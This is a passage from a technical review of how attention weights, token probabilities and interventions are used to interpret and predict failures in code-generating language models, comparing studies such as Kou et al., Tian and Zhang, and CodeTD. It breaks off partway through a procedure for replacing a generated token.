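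Password storage accounts for part of the difference. The ordinary assistant suggested only SHA-256, a hash function whose speed makes stolen passwords easier to guess, and every participant who used that assistant ended up with an insecure method. HiLDe also offered slower functions designed for passwords, with a note on why they are safer. No one used HiLDe to fix a flaw in which a symbolic link (a file that points to another) leads out of a protected directory, but one participant fixed it with the ordinary assistant after reading the documentation.

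The result doesn't show that raw entropy is useful after all, because the highlights depended on a second model's assessment of what matters. They also came with alternatives and explanations, so it's unclear how much the highlights themselves contributed. The explanations may have been essential. Participants in the Codex study had complained that a highlight didn't tell them what to change, and when Vasconcelos and colleagues showed them a design that listed alternative tokens without explanations, they saw little use in it.

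## What do attention patterns show when a model writes code?

Each attention weight links the position where the model is working to an earlier position in the text. Token probabilities can mark a step as uncertain, but they don't provide such links. A programmer might hope to learn from attention weights which phrase of the task led to a line of code, or whether the model overlooked a condition. Researchers dispute whether attention weights can explain a model's choices at all, but have used them to compare models with programmers, account for errors and predict failures.

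### Attention given and attention received

In one attention head, $a_{j,i}$ is the weight that position $j$ gives to an earlier position $i$. The weights form a triangular table with one row per position. The sum of a row's weights on the prompt is the share of a new token's attention that goes to the task description.

In the same notation, TokenScope's attention mass for token $i$ in a text of $N$ tokens is

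$$M_i = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{j=i+1}^{N} a_{j,i}$$

This can give early tokens a large advantage. Suppose a head divides its attention evenly over all the positions available to it in a text of 100 tokens. The first token then has an attention mass of 0.042, the 50th has 0.007 and the 90th has 0.001, purely because of their positions.

Attention mass also doesn't show whether the attention comes from a few tokens or many. Suppose 100 tokens follow a given token. The weights they give it add up to 2.5 if five of them give it 0.5 each and the rest give it nothing, but also if all 100 give it 0.025 each. *Adaptive Critical Token-Aware Retrieval for Repository-Level Code Generation* (Duan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) therefore averages only the five largest weights that a token receives from the next $k$ positions. This average is 0.5 in the first case and 0.025 in the second.

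All of this describes a single head. To get one picture for the whole model, researchers usually add up the attention weights of the heads in each layer, then use the first layer, the last layer or the sum of all layers. They also choose whether to use the weights computed while the model reads the prompt or while it writes the code.

An attention map may lack links that matter to the program. Anand, Verma and colleagues (2024), in *A Critical Study of What Code-LLMs (Do Not) Learn*, sorted tokens into identifiers and syntactic tokens, such as keywords. They found that the attention maps and hidden states of code models encode relations within each group but not between the two. The keyword `if` and the variable it tests belong to different groups, so a missing link between them would be weak evidence that the model ignored the variable.

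### Comparing models with programmers' markings

Kou, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Pay Similar Attention Like Human Programmers*, asked whether models attend to the same words in a task description as programmers do. Two of the researchers marked the words they considered essential in 1,138 Python tasks from HumanEval and MBPP. They marked data types, operations, conditions, and properties such as "largest" or "every". On average, a description had 29.6 words, and both researchers marked seven of them. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (1 is perfect and 0 is chance), was a little over 0.7.

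Kou and colleagues compared twelve ways of scoring the same words for the models. Six add up attention weights from the first, last or all layers, while the model is either reading or writing. Four use gradients, which measure how strongly the output responds to a tiny change in a token's input vector. Two change the description and measure the effect on the output. SHAP deletes words in various combinations, while BERT masking replaces one word at a time with a guess from BERT, a small language model, and measures how much the generated program changes. Kou and colleagues call all twelve results "model attention", but only the first six methods use attention weights. GPT-4's weights and gradients are not public, so they could score it only by changing the description.

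The table compares each method's ten highest-scoring tokens with the words that programmers marked. The scores are percentages of F1, which combines the share of chosen words that programmers marked with the share of marked words that the method chose. The attention and gradient columns use values from the writing stage.

| Model | Attention, first layer | Attention, last layer | Attention, all layers | Input × gradient | SHAP | BERT masking |
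|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InCoder-1.3B | 55.7 | 53.3 | 53.0 | 41.6 | 41.8 | 50.8 |
| CodeParrot-1.5B | 51.9 | 58.4 | 53.0 | 56.7 | 40.9 | 52.3 |
| CodeGen-2.7B | 31.3 | 45.2 | 39.3 | 49.2 | 41.1 | 52.0 |
| PolyCoder-2.7B | 51.3 | 46.1 | 46.8 | 44.5 | 42.0 | 51.0 |
| GPT-J-6B | 26.5 | 33.1 | 39.9 | 47.4 | 41.7 | 51.0 |
| GPT-4 | – | – | – | – | 42.9 | 46.0 |

For a description of average length, ten random words would score about 28 per cent and a perfect choice about 82. GPT-J's first layer is therefore no better than chance. The first layer scores best for InCoder and PolyCoder, the last for CodeParrot and CodeGen, and the sum of all layers for GPT-J. Kou and colleagues recommend the last layer because it has the best average, but for GPT-J it would give a rather different result from the sum of all layers.

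They conclude that models and programmers are consistently misaligned, and that models "do not reason programming tasks like human programmers". The overlap is certainly only partial, but the result for 20 words is no evidence of misalignment. Only seven words are marked, so even a perfect choice of 20 words instead of ten would score only about 52 per cent, and BERT masking averages 52.1 per cent.

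Models that agree more with programmers don't solve more tasks either. CodeParrot has the highest agreement score in the table but solved only 3.6 per cent of the tasks. GPT-4 solved 67 per cent but agreed with programmers less than any other model when measured by BERT masking.

#### Agreement is not faithfulness

Comparing a method's scores with programmers' markings tests whether the scores are plausible, in Jacovi and Goldberg's sense, but not whether they are faithful. A method that ignored the model and highlighted every noun, verb and number would agree with programmers fairly well. If a model based its code on an irrelevant phrase, a faithful method would have to highlight that phrase and so disagree with the programmers.

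BERT masking may agree with programmers partly because of how it assigns importance. When BERT guesses the original word, as it often will for "the" or "of", the description stays the same and the word gets no importance. Programmers don't mark such words either. The method's scores range only from 50.8 to 52.3 across the five open models, although these models differ greatly in ability. This would be odd if the scores mainly reflected how each model works.

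#### Five patterns in failing programs

Kou and colleagues then examined 211 failing programs, 172 by CodeGen and 39 by GPT-4, to see whether the BERT masking scores could explain the errors. They identified five patterns:

| Pattern | Programs |
|---|---|
| Missing attention to a critical condition | 6 |
| Missing attention to words describing an operation or a data object | 13 |
| Missing attention to the operation itself | 6 |
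| Missing attention to a data type | 7 |
| Attention to the right word, but wrong mapping to code | 25 |

In an example of the first pattern, the task is to match an "a" followed by zero or more "b"s. CodeGen wrote `string.count('ab') >= 1`, which requires at least one "b". None of the most important tokens were in the phrase "followed by zero or more". In an example of the last pattern, the task is to compute the $n$th Bell number, a quantity from combinatorics. The word "bell" scored highly, but CodeGen wrote a function for factorials.

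The patterns cover 57 of the failed programs, or 27 per cent. In the largest group, the model attended to the right word, so missing attention to that word accounts for only 32 programs, or 15 per cent. The patterns cover 31 per cent of CodeGen's failures but only three of GPT-4's 39, or 8 per cent.

Even the 15 per cent may be too high, because Kou and colleagues looked for the patterns only in failing programs. Across all tasks, CodeGen's ten most important tokens covered 69 per cent of the marked words, so about two of the seven in an average description were left out. If important words also lack attention when a program passes, finding such a word after a failure doesn't explain the failure. The researchers also already knew the error when they looked for a word to match it.

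#### What programmers preferred

In a user study, 22 students saw eight tasks and CodeGen's code for each. Highlights marked the ten most important words according to SHAP, input × gradient or attention weights. The students rated how well the highlights matched their own attention on a scale from 1 to 7, giving SHAP 5.13, gradients 4.59 and attention weights 3.62. They also found SHAP better at explaining why the code succeeded or failed, and most wanted to see its highlights in real work. The paper describes the attention weights as coming from the last layer in one place and from all layers in another.

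The students' ratings conflict with the markings. For CodeGen, SHAP matched the marked words less well than gradients did (41.1 against 49.2), yet the students thought SHAP matched their attention better. So even plausibility depends on who is asked and how. After seeing the highlights, 14 of the 22 students still said they lacked trust in the model. Some wanted to know which words of the task had produced which parts of the code, which a single score per word can't show.

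### Comparing models with eye movements

Eye tracking records where programmers look, so they don't have to decide which words matter. In *Follow-up Attention*, Paltenghi, Pandita and colleagues (2022) recorded 92 sessions with 25 developers who answered questions about Python, C++ and C# programs, such as whether two threads could block each other. Three open models answered the same questions. The attention weights of the largest, the 16-billion-parameter CodeGen, correlated best with where the developers looked, but the correlation was only 0.23.

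Paltenghi and colleagues also tried ten ways of processing CodeGen's attention weights to predict which line a developer would look at next. Their own method, follow-up attention, was the most accurate at 47 per cent, compared with 42.3 per cent for a baseline that used other developers' sessions with the code. Attention weights therefore contain useful information about which parts of a program are related. But the method was meant to help people explore code, and it can do that without showing how the model reached its answer.

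*Do Machines and Humans Focus on Similar Code?* (Li, McMillan and colleagues, 2024) found no such agreement in code summarisation. Twenty-seven programmers wrote summaries of Java methods while an eye tracker recorded how often and how long they looked at each part. Six models, including GPT-4 and Code Llama, summarised 68 of the same methods, and SHAP measured how much each part of the code affected their summaries.

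No pairing of a model with a measure of human gaze gave a statistically significant correlation in more than 22 per cent of the methods. For each pairing, the significant correlations averaged between −0.33 and 0.01. Li and colleagues observe that these correlations tended to be near 0.5 or −0.5, and conclude that the relationship varies a lot from method to method. Counting only significant correlations probably exaggerates this variation, because in a method with 20 parts, a correlation has to be above about 0.45 or below about −0.45 to be significant.

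The models agreed with one another much more closely than with human gaze, with average correlations of 0.55 to 0.76 where these were significant. A closer match with human gaze was not associated with better summaries.

The three studies differ in almost everything that could affect the result:

| | Kou and colleagues | Paltenghi and colleagues | Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Writing code from a description | Answering questions about code | Summarising code |
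| Human measure | Words marked as essential | Eye movements | Eye movements |
| Model measure | Attention weights, gradients and changed prompts | Attention weights | SHAP |
| Agreement | Partial | Weakly positive | No general correlation |

Programmers mark the code they think matters. Their eye movements also show what is hard to read, since people look longer at code that takes effort. SHAP instead measures how much the output changes when part of the input is removed. If a comment already describes what a loop does, a programmer may still study the loop carefully, while a model can write its summary from the comment. Li and colleagues found that the models relied more on comments than people did, and less on method calls.

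The positive result used attention weights and the negative one used SHAP, but the tasks also differed, so these results don't show that attention weights are the better measure. A fair comparison would apply both measures to the same models and the same task.

### Does attention to the prompt fade?

A model that writes a long function has more and more of its own code to attend to. Tian and Zhang (2025), in *Selective Prompt Anchoring for Code Generation*, argue that it therefore pays less attention to the prompt and begins to overlook requirements. They measured this in five code models by adding up the attention heads in the last layer and computing the prompt's share:

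$$\alpha = \frac{\text{attention to the prompt}}{\text{attention to the prompt} + \text{attention to the generated code}}$$

The share fell as the models wrote more code, and a gradient-based measure showed a similar decline. Tian and Zhang chose the last layer partly because they understood Kou and colleagues to have shown that it gives the most accurate picture of attention. Kou and colleagues had in fact shown that it agreed best with programmers on average.

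Some decline in the prompt's share of attention is unavoidable as the code gets longer. If a head spread its attention evenly, a prompt of 150 tokens would receive 75 per cent of it after 50 tokens of code and 27 per cent after 400. The ratio doesn't correct for this, so a falling share doesn't show that the model neglects the prompt. That would require evidence that the share falls faster than it would from the growth of the text alone.

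Tian and Zhang also point out that failing programs are longer. On LiveCodeBench, failing programs were on average 59 per cent longer than passing ones, and longer at every level of difficulty. But problems within each level still vary in difficulty, and harder problems need longer programs.

The results by prompt length don't clearly support the argument either. The models solved 74.3 per cent of the HumanEval tasks with the shortest prompts and 30.8 per cent of those with the longest. Tian and Zhang attribute the drop to more severe dilution, but a longer prompt should keep a larger share of the attention by their own ratio.

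#### Strengthening the prompt

Their remedy, Selective Prompt Anchoring, runs the model twice at every step. One run sees the normal prompt. In the other, a neutral filler takes the place of the selected text, usually the task description. The method then exaggerates the difference between the two sets of logits:

$$z' = z_{\text{mask}} + \omega\,(z - z_{\text{mask}})$$

With $\omega = 1$, the logits are unchanged. Suppose token A has a logit of 2.0 with the description and 1.0 without it, while token B has 2.1 in both cases. Normally B is more probable. With $\omega = 1.3$, A's logit rises to 2.3 and overtakes B's, because the description raises A's logit but not B's. The best values of $\omega$ were between 1.05 and 1.6, depending on the model and benchmark.

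The largest gain was with DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B on HumanEval, where the share of solved problems rose from 75.6 to 88.5 per cent. Tian and Zhang used the benchmark's tests to apply the method only when the model's first program had failed, so it could not break a working program. When they applied it to every task, the gain fell from 12.9 to 7.6 percentage points. The average gain over six models on HumanEval was then 4.7 points, which is still substantial for a method that needs no training.

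When applied to every task, the method helped most on long prompts, with average gains of 11.7 points for the longest third and 1.1 for the shortest. DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B accounts for much of this difference, and without it the average gain for the longest third is 8.8. Its gains for the three thirds, from shortest to longest, were −1.8, 14.5 and 26.0 points, an average of about 13, but elsewhere the paper gives its gain on the whole benchmark as 3.1.

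Prompt anchoring doesn't change the attention weights. Its gains are good evidence that the task description often has too little effect on the choice of token, but they don't show that low attention weights are the reason. PASTA, an earlier method that does edit the weights of selected attention heads, gained only 1.2 points on HumanEval with three older models, compared with 7.3 for prompt anchoring.

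Tian and Zhang also tried strengthening only the words that programmers had marked as essential in Kou and colleagues' data. This gained 3.7 points on HumanEval, less than the 5.5 points from strengthening the whole description. They suggest that the model needs different words at different steps, and that separators and other tokens with little meaning may also help it.

### Predicting faulty code from attention

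Attention weights can also help predict failure without anyone interpreting them. *CodeTD* (Voronkova, Trofimov and colleagues, September 2026) treats each attention map as a graph. Every token is a point, and the distance between two tokens is 1 minus the attention weight between them. The method starts with all the prompt tokens connected to each other, adds the other links from shortest to longest, and records the distance at which each generated token becomes connected to the prompt.

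Suppose a model has written two tokens. The first has an attention weight of 0.7 on a prompt token, so it joins the prompt at a distance of 0.3. The second has a weight of 0.6 on the first and no more than 0.2 on any prompt token, so it joins through the first at a distance of 0.4. The two distances add up to 0.7. This sum is the feature called MTD₀, which CodeTD divides by the number of generated tokens. A token can thus count as well connected to the prompt even if it attends little to the prompt itself.

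CodeTD computes this feature in both directions, from prompt to code and from code to prompt. A second pair of features, MTD₁, measures loops in which a chain of generated tokens links two prompt tokens. The last pair is the average weight that tokens give to their own position, calculated separately for the prompt and the code. These six numbers from every head go into a classifier, which learns from programs that passed or failed their tests.

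The table shows the AUROC on MBPP for four models of about 7 billion parameters. In the first three columns, the training and test problems are different but come from the same benchmark. In the last column, the classifier learned from HumanEval.

| Model | Mean log probability | Own-position weights only | CodeTD | CodeTD, trained on HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarCoder2 | 0.619 | 0.801 | 0.814 | 0.677 |
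| DeepSeek-Coder | 0.607 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.699 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 0.616 | 0.765 | 0.809 | 0.709 |
| Magicoder | 0.600 | 0.804 | 0.807 | 0.735 |

CodeTD predicts whether a program works far better than the average log probability, which needs no training. It can also distinguish working from failing attempts at the same problem, which a high AUROC alone doesn't show. When Voronkova and colleagues used it to pick one of DeepSeek-Coder's programs for each HumanEval problem, 56.7 per cent of the chosen programs worked, compared with 39.1 per cent for a random pick.

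CodeTD's scores drop when it is trained on one benchmark and tested on another. When it was trained on MBPP and tested on HumanEval, it did worse than the average log probability for two of five models, and its AUROC for Magicoder was only 0.569. Asking DeepSeek R1, a much larger model with 671 billion parameters, whether the MBPP programs were correct worked better than CodeTD, with an AUROC of 0.899. Adding CodeTD's features raised this to 0.932, so they contain some information that R1's answers lack.

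#### What the classifier detects

Voronkova and colleagues think CodeTD works because a model's attention drifts away from the prompt when it writes faulty code. The second column of the table makes this doubtful, because the attention weight that tokens give to their own position predicts failure almost as well as all the features together, even though it doesn't measure links between prompt and code. The paper is also inconsistent about the direction of the effect. According to the main text, a low MTD score means that the code is detached from the prompt, but according to the definition and an appendix, a high score does. A classifier can learn either rule, so the inconsistency doesn't affect the AUROC, but explaining the failures requires knowing which direction is correct.

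They also tested whether less attention to the prompt causes functional errors by masking half of the prompt's tokens. CodeLlama-7B then solved 15.0 per cent of the HumanEval problems instead of 25.9 per cent, while the share of programs with correct syntax hardly changed. They take this as direct evidence that less attention does cause such errors. But masking also removes information about the task, so the extra failures may come from the missing information rather than from reduced attention.

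The features can also come from a model that didn't write the code. Voronkova and colleagues fed each model's programs to other models and computed the features from their attention. Features from Magicoder worked best for most of the models' programs, ahead of those from the much larger DeepSeek-Coder-33B, and features from StarCoder2-7B were consistently the worst. As with the probes that read hidden states, much of the signal seems to be available to a second model that reads the finished code, so it reveals little about how the first model wrote it. CodeTD also can't locate a bug in the code.

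### Attention received as a sign of importance

Duan and colleagues, also writing in September 2026, do try to find important places in the code. They study functions inside larger projects, where a model often has to use a name or helper function that it hasn't seen. In one of their examples, a function should remove the oldest item from a cache. The correct code begins with `next`, which gets the first key from a list that records the order. The model wrote `self` instead and built the rest of the function around a wrong call. They call such decisive positions critical tokens.

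ACTOR has a small classifier that reads the model's hidden state at each step. When the classifier predicts a critical token, ACTOR searches the project for relevant code and gives it to the model. To train the classifier, the researchers ran models through existing functions from 102 projects. They labelled a token as critical if the model's first choice differed from the real token, the entropy was above a threshold, or the average of the five largest attention weights the token received from later tokens was above a threshold.

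This rule is much broader than the idea behind it, because none of its conditions checks whether a different token would have led to a different result. A model may predict a function name correctly and with near certainty, yet the name counts as critical if later tokens attend to it strongly. A harmless choice between two variable names can also count as critical because of its high entropy alone.

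About 5 to 11 per cent of positions are critical by this definition. ACTOR achieved relative gains over the best earlier methods of 8.4 per cent on RepoExec and 15.4 per cent on CoderEval, two benchmarks of functions from real projects. These gains suggest that critical positions are good places to look up more of the project, but a lookup can help wherever the model lacks information, whether or not the token there decides what the program becomes.

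## Do attention weights explain why a token was chosen?

Many studies that use attention assume that a large weight means a strong influence. Voronkova and colleagues, for instance, interpret each weight as an "interaction force" between two tokens. A serious argument for this assumption is that only attention can move information between positions in a decoder-only transformer. The other part of each layer, the feed-forward part, processes each position separately. If a model writes `<=` because the docstring says "inclusive", some attention head must have moved information out of the docstring.

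This is correct, but it doesn't justify inferring a token's influence from an attention heat map. The reader must also assume that the weight measures how much a head takes from a position, that the vector at that position represents the token shown there, and that what the head takes affects the next token.

### From a weight to an influence

The vectors in a head's weighted average, its value vectors, can differ in length. Write $a_{t,j}$ for the weight that position $t$ gives to position $j$, and $v_j$ for the value vector after the head's output matrix. The head adds this sum to the vector at position $t$:

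$$o_t = \sum_{j \le t} a_{t,j}\,v_j$$

The contribution of position $j$ therefore has length $a_{t,j}\,\lVert v_j \rVert$. Suppose a head gives a weight of 0.8 to a line break whose value vector has length 0.1, and 0.2 to the variable `hi`, whose value vector has length 2. The line break contributes 0.08 and the variable 0.4. A heat map of the weights would show the line break as four times as important as the variable, although it contributes only a fifth as much.

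The direction of a contribution matters as well as its length. A contribution that raises the logits of `<` and `<=` by 3 each leaves the odds between them unchanged. A much smaller one that raises only the logit of `<=`, by 0.5, increases the odds of `<=` over `<` by 65 per cent. *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* (Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues, 2023) therefore measures how much each token adds to the difference between two logits. After "A report about the Impressionists", GPT-2 Small gives "has" a probability of 2.2 per cent and "have" 0.1 per cent. The method attributes the preference for "has" to "report", the word the verb must agree with.

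Two heads in CodeLlama-7b show that attention weights may reveal little about which token a head favours. In *Mechanistic Understanding of Language Models in Syntactic Code Completion*, Miller, Rai and Yao (2025) had the model add the missing closing brackets to lines such as `print(str(str(12`. The model writes up to four closing brackets as a single token. One head in layer 27 and one in layer 30 had similar attention patterns, with most of the weight on the name of a function whose bracket was still open. The head in layer 30 favoured the correct token whether the line needed two, three or four brackets, while the head in layer 27 always favoured two. So when three brackets were missing, the two heads had similar attention patterns, but one favoured the right token and the other a wrong one. Miller and colleagues found this by converting each head's output into logits, but they did not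 switch either head off.

### Later layers and the residual path

The mixing of earlier tokens into each vector complicates this calculation further. Ferrando and colleagues show how with a text whose next word is "time". The vectors at the second and third positions add 10 and 4 to the logit of "time". But the word "upon" supplies half of the first vector and a quarter of the second, so its share is

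$$10 \times \tfrac{1}{2} + 4 \times \tfrac{1}{4} = 6$$

The same can happen in code. By a late layer, the colon at the end of a function's first line may contain information about the function's name and parameters. A head that attends to the colon could be using that information, even though the heat map highlights a punctuation mark.

The residual path carries the vector at each position from layer to layer. A head's weights sum to 1 whether the head changes this vector a lot or hardly at all, so they don't show how much the head matters. They also don't show what the feed-forward layers add. After `import numpy as`, a head can fetch information from `numpy`, but if the abbreviation `np` appears nowhere in the text, the model must supply it from its own parameters.

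Ferrando and colleagues' full method accounts for both value vectors and mixing. They tested it on GPT-2, OPT and BLOOM models by checking how highly it ranked the word that determines the correct grammatical form. It did better than gradients or deleting words one at a time. But this test, like the comparison with programmers' markings, mainly measures plausibility, so deletion's lower score does not show that it is less faithful.

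### The dispute of 2019

The best-known dispute about attention as explanation concerned much smaller models. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) mostly studied classifiers built on a BiLSTM, a recurrent network that reads text in both directions, with one attention layer just before the output. The tasks included judging film reviews, detecting diagnoses in hospital notes and answering questions. Jain and Wallace reasoned that if attention weights explain a prediction, the weights should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and changing them should change the prediction.

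Jain and Wallace found that attention weights did not consistently match other measures of a word's importance, and that changing the weights did not consistently change the output. The rank correlation between attention weights and gradients was 0.37 for film reviews and about 0.1 for newsgroup posts. Correlations with the effect of deleting each word were similarly weak. They then kept the trained network fixed and changed only the attention weights. Shuffling these often made little difference to the output. For each text, they also searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals but changed the output by no more than 0.01. In one negative review, the original weights emphasised "waste" and the new ones emphasised "was", yet the classifier's output was the same.

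In one exception, when a hospital note did indicate diabetes, changing the weights usually changed the prediction, probably because a few words were decisive. Attention weights also correlated much more strongly with gradients, at about 0.65 for film reviews, in a simpler network that processed each word separately before the attention layer. Jain and Wallace suspect that the BiLSTM's vectors cause the problem, because every word in the text can influence each vector. Transformers also mix information across positions, so their later layers probably have the same difficulty.

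In *Is Attention Interpretable?* (2019), Serrano and Smith set the largest attention weight to zero, rescaled the others and checked whether the classifier's decision changed, then did the same with a randomly chosen weight. They called the results for single weights "tentatively positive" for attention, but in many cases neither removal changed the decision. A later survey, *Attention, please! A survey of Neural Attention Models in Deep Learning* (2021), similarly reports that in erasure tests higher weights generally have more impact, but the highest weights together often fail to identify what mattered most.

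Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected that Jain and Wallace's alternative weights did not come from any trained model. An average film review in the data has 179 tokens and the classifier outputs a single number, so many combinations of weights will produce the same result. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that attention can provide *an* explanation, even if it is not the only one.

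Wiegreffe and Pinter proposed several tests to replace Jain and Wallace's search. In one, they trained classifiers whose attention weights were all equal. On a set of news articles, the F1 score fell only from 0.964 to 0.960. Attention was barely needed for that task, so its failure to explain the predictions there is weak evidence about attention in general. In another test, they trained complete models to match the original predictions while attending to different words. They found such models, but the attention weights differed less from the originals than the search had suggested.

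They also used the weights to guide a simpler network that processed each word separately. On film reviews, this network had an F1 score of 0.905 with the original weights, 0.863 with equal weights and 0.700 with weights from a model trained to produce different attention weights. The original weights therefore identify words useful for the task, but this doesn't establish that the original classifier relied on those words for a particular prediction.

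The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Wiegreffe and Pinter confirm that alternative weights exist for some tasks and warn against treating attention as the "one true, faithful interpretation". The papers differ mainly on whether an explanation has to be unique. For debugging, I think Jain and Wallace's stricter standard is right, because if two heat maps highlight different words but are both compatible with the same output, a programmer can't tell from either which word to change.

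None of these results transfers directly to code models. CodeLlama-7b has 1,024 heads in 32 layers, later heads work on what earlier ones produced, and the model makes a new choice at every token. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) reports that using attention to attribute a language model's output to parts of its context was accurate for some models and highly inaccurate for others. It proposes learning how useful each head is for predicting what happens when earlier tokens are removed. Attention then provides an estimate that takes little compute, which can be judged against the effect of actually removing the tokens.

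### Attention sinks

Softmax makes a head's weights sum to 1 even when nothing in the text is relevant to that head. Many heads then put most of their weight on one position, called an attention sink, whose value vector may add very little to the head's output. The sink is often the first token, but delimiters such as full stops and line breaks can also act as sinks.

An attention sink can take up a large share of the attention. In *Progressive Cramming* (2026), a learned vector that encodes a whole text occupies the first position in the input of Llama-3.1-8B and received 20 to 60 per cent of the attention in some middle layers. Because this vector contains useful information, a high weight on it could mean that heads are using that information or merely that the position is acting as a sink. The paper calls this evidence correlational.

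Models also concentrate their attention on a few tokens when they process code. In *Automated Attention Pattern Discovery at Scale in Large Language Models*, Katzy, Popescu and colleagues (2026) trained an image model to recognise StarCoder2's attention patterns on Java code. Because of this concentration, the image model failed to reconstruct the patterns properly until they put the weights on a logarithmic scale. In *Failure by Interference*, a study of closing brackets, Rai, Moran and colleagues (2025) left the begin-of-sentence token out of their attention pictures. One of the less reliable heads they show gave that token most of its attention.

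Suppose that, after `while lo`, a head gives 0.70 of its attention to the first token, 0.12 to a line break, 0.08 to a colon, 0.06 to `hi` and 0.04 to everything else. On an ordinary colour scale, only the first token stands out. If the tool hides that token and rescales the rest, the line break rises to 0.40, the colon to 0.27 and `hi` to 0.20. A logarithmic scale would make all four of these tokens visible. A reader could draw three different conclusions about what the same head attends to, depending on the display.

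Code makes the problem worse because nearly every line contains brackets, colons and a line break. A heat map that highlights these tokens may look as if the model is following the program's structure when they are only acting as attention sinks. Hiding all delimiters could also mislead, since some may hold information from earlier tokens.

Averaging over heads can hide the heads that matter. If 28 of 32 heads give 0.9 to the first token and the other four give 0.8 to `hi`, the averages are 0.79 for the first token and 0.10 for `hi`. Sinks also affect summary measures. Tian and Zhang's measure of attention to the prompt includes weight on the first token. Esmaeili's TokenScope can add up attention over units of syntax, so a statement's total may include weight on its brackets.

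### Cutting an attention edge

An attention edge is the link from one position to another within a head. To test whether an edge matters, researchers can block it and see how the probability of the next token changes. They set the edge's score to minus infinity before the softmax, which makes its weight zero and increases the other weights. If a head gives a weight of 0.5 to `hi`, 0.3 to the first token and 0.2 to a colon, blocking the edge to `hi` changes the weights to 0, 0.6 and 0.4.

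*Map the Flow* (2025), a study of video models, measures the effect of such a knockout as a relative change in probability:

$$\frac{p_{\text{knockout}} - p_{\text{base}}}{p_{\text{base}}} \times 100$$

If blocking the edge lowers the probability of `<=` by 75 per cent, from 0.80 to 0.20, part of the drop could come from the increased weights on other positions, so a control is needed. *Cultural Binding Heads in Language Models* (2026) compares blocking the suspected edge with blocking an edge to an unrelated group of people named in the same prompt. For code, the control could be to block the edge to another variable that has a similar attention weight.

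Knockout experiments often confirm that a link between tokens matters. *Mamba Knockout for Unraveling Factual Information Flow* (2025) blocked the last token's access to the subject of a factual statement. Doing this in the later middle layers clearly lowered the probability of the correct answer, both in GPT-2 and in Mamba models, which work differently from transformers.

A small effect from blocking attention is harder to interpret. *Ask Twice, Look Twice* (2026) studied models that answer questions about images. Blocking the answer from attending directly to a question placed after the image lowered accuracy only from 0.588 to 0.532. The model could still use the question because the tokens between the question and the answer had picked up its content, and the answer could still attend to those tokens. In a code prompt, tokens after the docstring can pass on its content in the same way,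 so the docstring may have determined a token even if blocking direct attention to it changes nothing.

### Switching off or strengthening a head

Researchers can also ablate a head by setting its whole output to zero. Later layers then receive different vectors, which can change their attention weights too. *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition* (2025) describes a way to separate these effects by recording all the attention weights in a normal run and reusing them in a second run with the head switched off. In the paper's experiments, this gave similar results to ordinary ablation.

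Katzy and colleagues tried ablation on StarCoder2 models with 3, 7 and 15 billion parameters. They first trained a classifier to predict from the attention patterns whether the model would complete a piece of Java code correctly. The classifier was right 55 to 70 per cent of the time, depending on the task, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. They then switched off increasing numbers of the attention heads that had most affected the classifier's predictions. For each task, they used 1,000 correct and 1,000 incorrect completions from the model.

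Switching off a few heads improved predictions. When predicting the end of a line, the largest model made up to 271 more correct predictions on net. The paper reports this as a 13.6 per cent increase in accuracy, but half of the test cases were errors by design, so one shouldn't expect the same gain in ordinary use. Switching off too many heads made every correct prediction wrong. In the smallest model, which has 720 heads, this happened after the researchers removed 100 to 400, depending on the task and how they chose the heads. Predictions worsened more gradually when they removed heads at random.

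Katzy and colleagues found that accuracy rose when they removed attention heads whose patterns were associated with wrong answers, and also when they removed heads whose patterns were associated with right ones. So a pattern that tends to accompany correct code may come from a head that lowers the model's accuracy. They suggest that removing a few heads settles a competition between mechanisms in the model, but say this needs more research.

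Rai and colleagues strengthened selected attention heads by multiplying their outputs by between 1.1 and 2. They tested seven models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters on synthetic lines with missing brackets. GPT-2 XL never produced three closing brackets correctly on its own, but did so every time after they strengthened five heads. Strengthening only one head doesn't change its own attention weights for the same text, so the prediction can change while that head's heat map stays the same.

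This shows that the heads can determine the token, but not that they did so in the original run. Other sets of heads may also be able to determine it. In Pythia-6.9B, two sets of four heads, with no head in common, each brought accuracy on four brackets close to 100 per cent. Switching off one set might therefore have little effect even if the model normally uses it. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) also describes "massive redundancy" among heads and notes that pruning can remove most of them while keeping performance acceptable.

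Changing heads can affect whole programs as well as single brackets. In *Manifold-Guided Attention Steering*, Li, Guruprasad and colleagues (2026) learned how the outputs of certain heads differ between correct and incorrect solutions. During generation, their method corrects a head when its output moves too far towards the incorrect ones. With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, this raised the share of HumanEval problems solved from 56.1 to 60.4 per cent, a gain of seven problems. A simpler method that makes a fixed adjustment reached 59.1 per cent. Both methods alter vectors inside the network, so the gains don't show that the attention weights would have revealed the errors.

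### What a heat map can support

Suppose a programmer sees a dark square linking `<=` to `hi` in one attention head's heat map. The table lists claims they might make about this step and the evidence each one needs.

| Claim | Evidence required |
|---|---|
| The head gave 60 per cent of its weight to the position of `hi` | The heat map |
| Most of the head's output came from that position | The weights and the value vectors |
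| The link to `hi` made `<=` more probable | An edge knockout, with a control edge |
| The model needed this head to choose `<=` | Ablation of the head |
| The model ignored the docstring | Runs with a changed docstring |

The heat map alone supports only the first claim. A successful knockout shows only that the edge affected the probability of this token, not that choosing `<=` determined how the program turned out.

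Heat maps are still useful for deciding which edges to test, because every step has far too many to cut one by one. Ranking the edges by weight alone would put many sinks at the top. Multiplying each weight by the norm of its value vector should move most of these sinks down, and it takes little extra computation.

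## What happens when one generated token is replaced?

To test whether a token determined how the program turned out, researchers replace it, let the model write the rest again and compare the two programs. Knockouts and ablations don't test this, since they only show how parts of the network affect the next token.

### From one branch to many rollouts

Suppose a model is writing a function that checks whether `n` is a prime number and has already dealt with numbers below 2. The next line can start with `for`, for a loop over possible divisors, or with `return`, for a single expression that gives the answer. The model gives `for` a probability of 0.6 and `return` 0.4, and it writes `for`. The procedure for finding out what difference this made has four steps:

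1. Keep the prompt and all the code before this line as a fixed prefix.
2. Add `return` in place of `for`.
3. Let the model continue from there to the end of the function.
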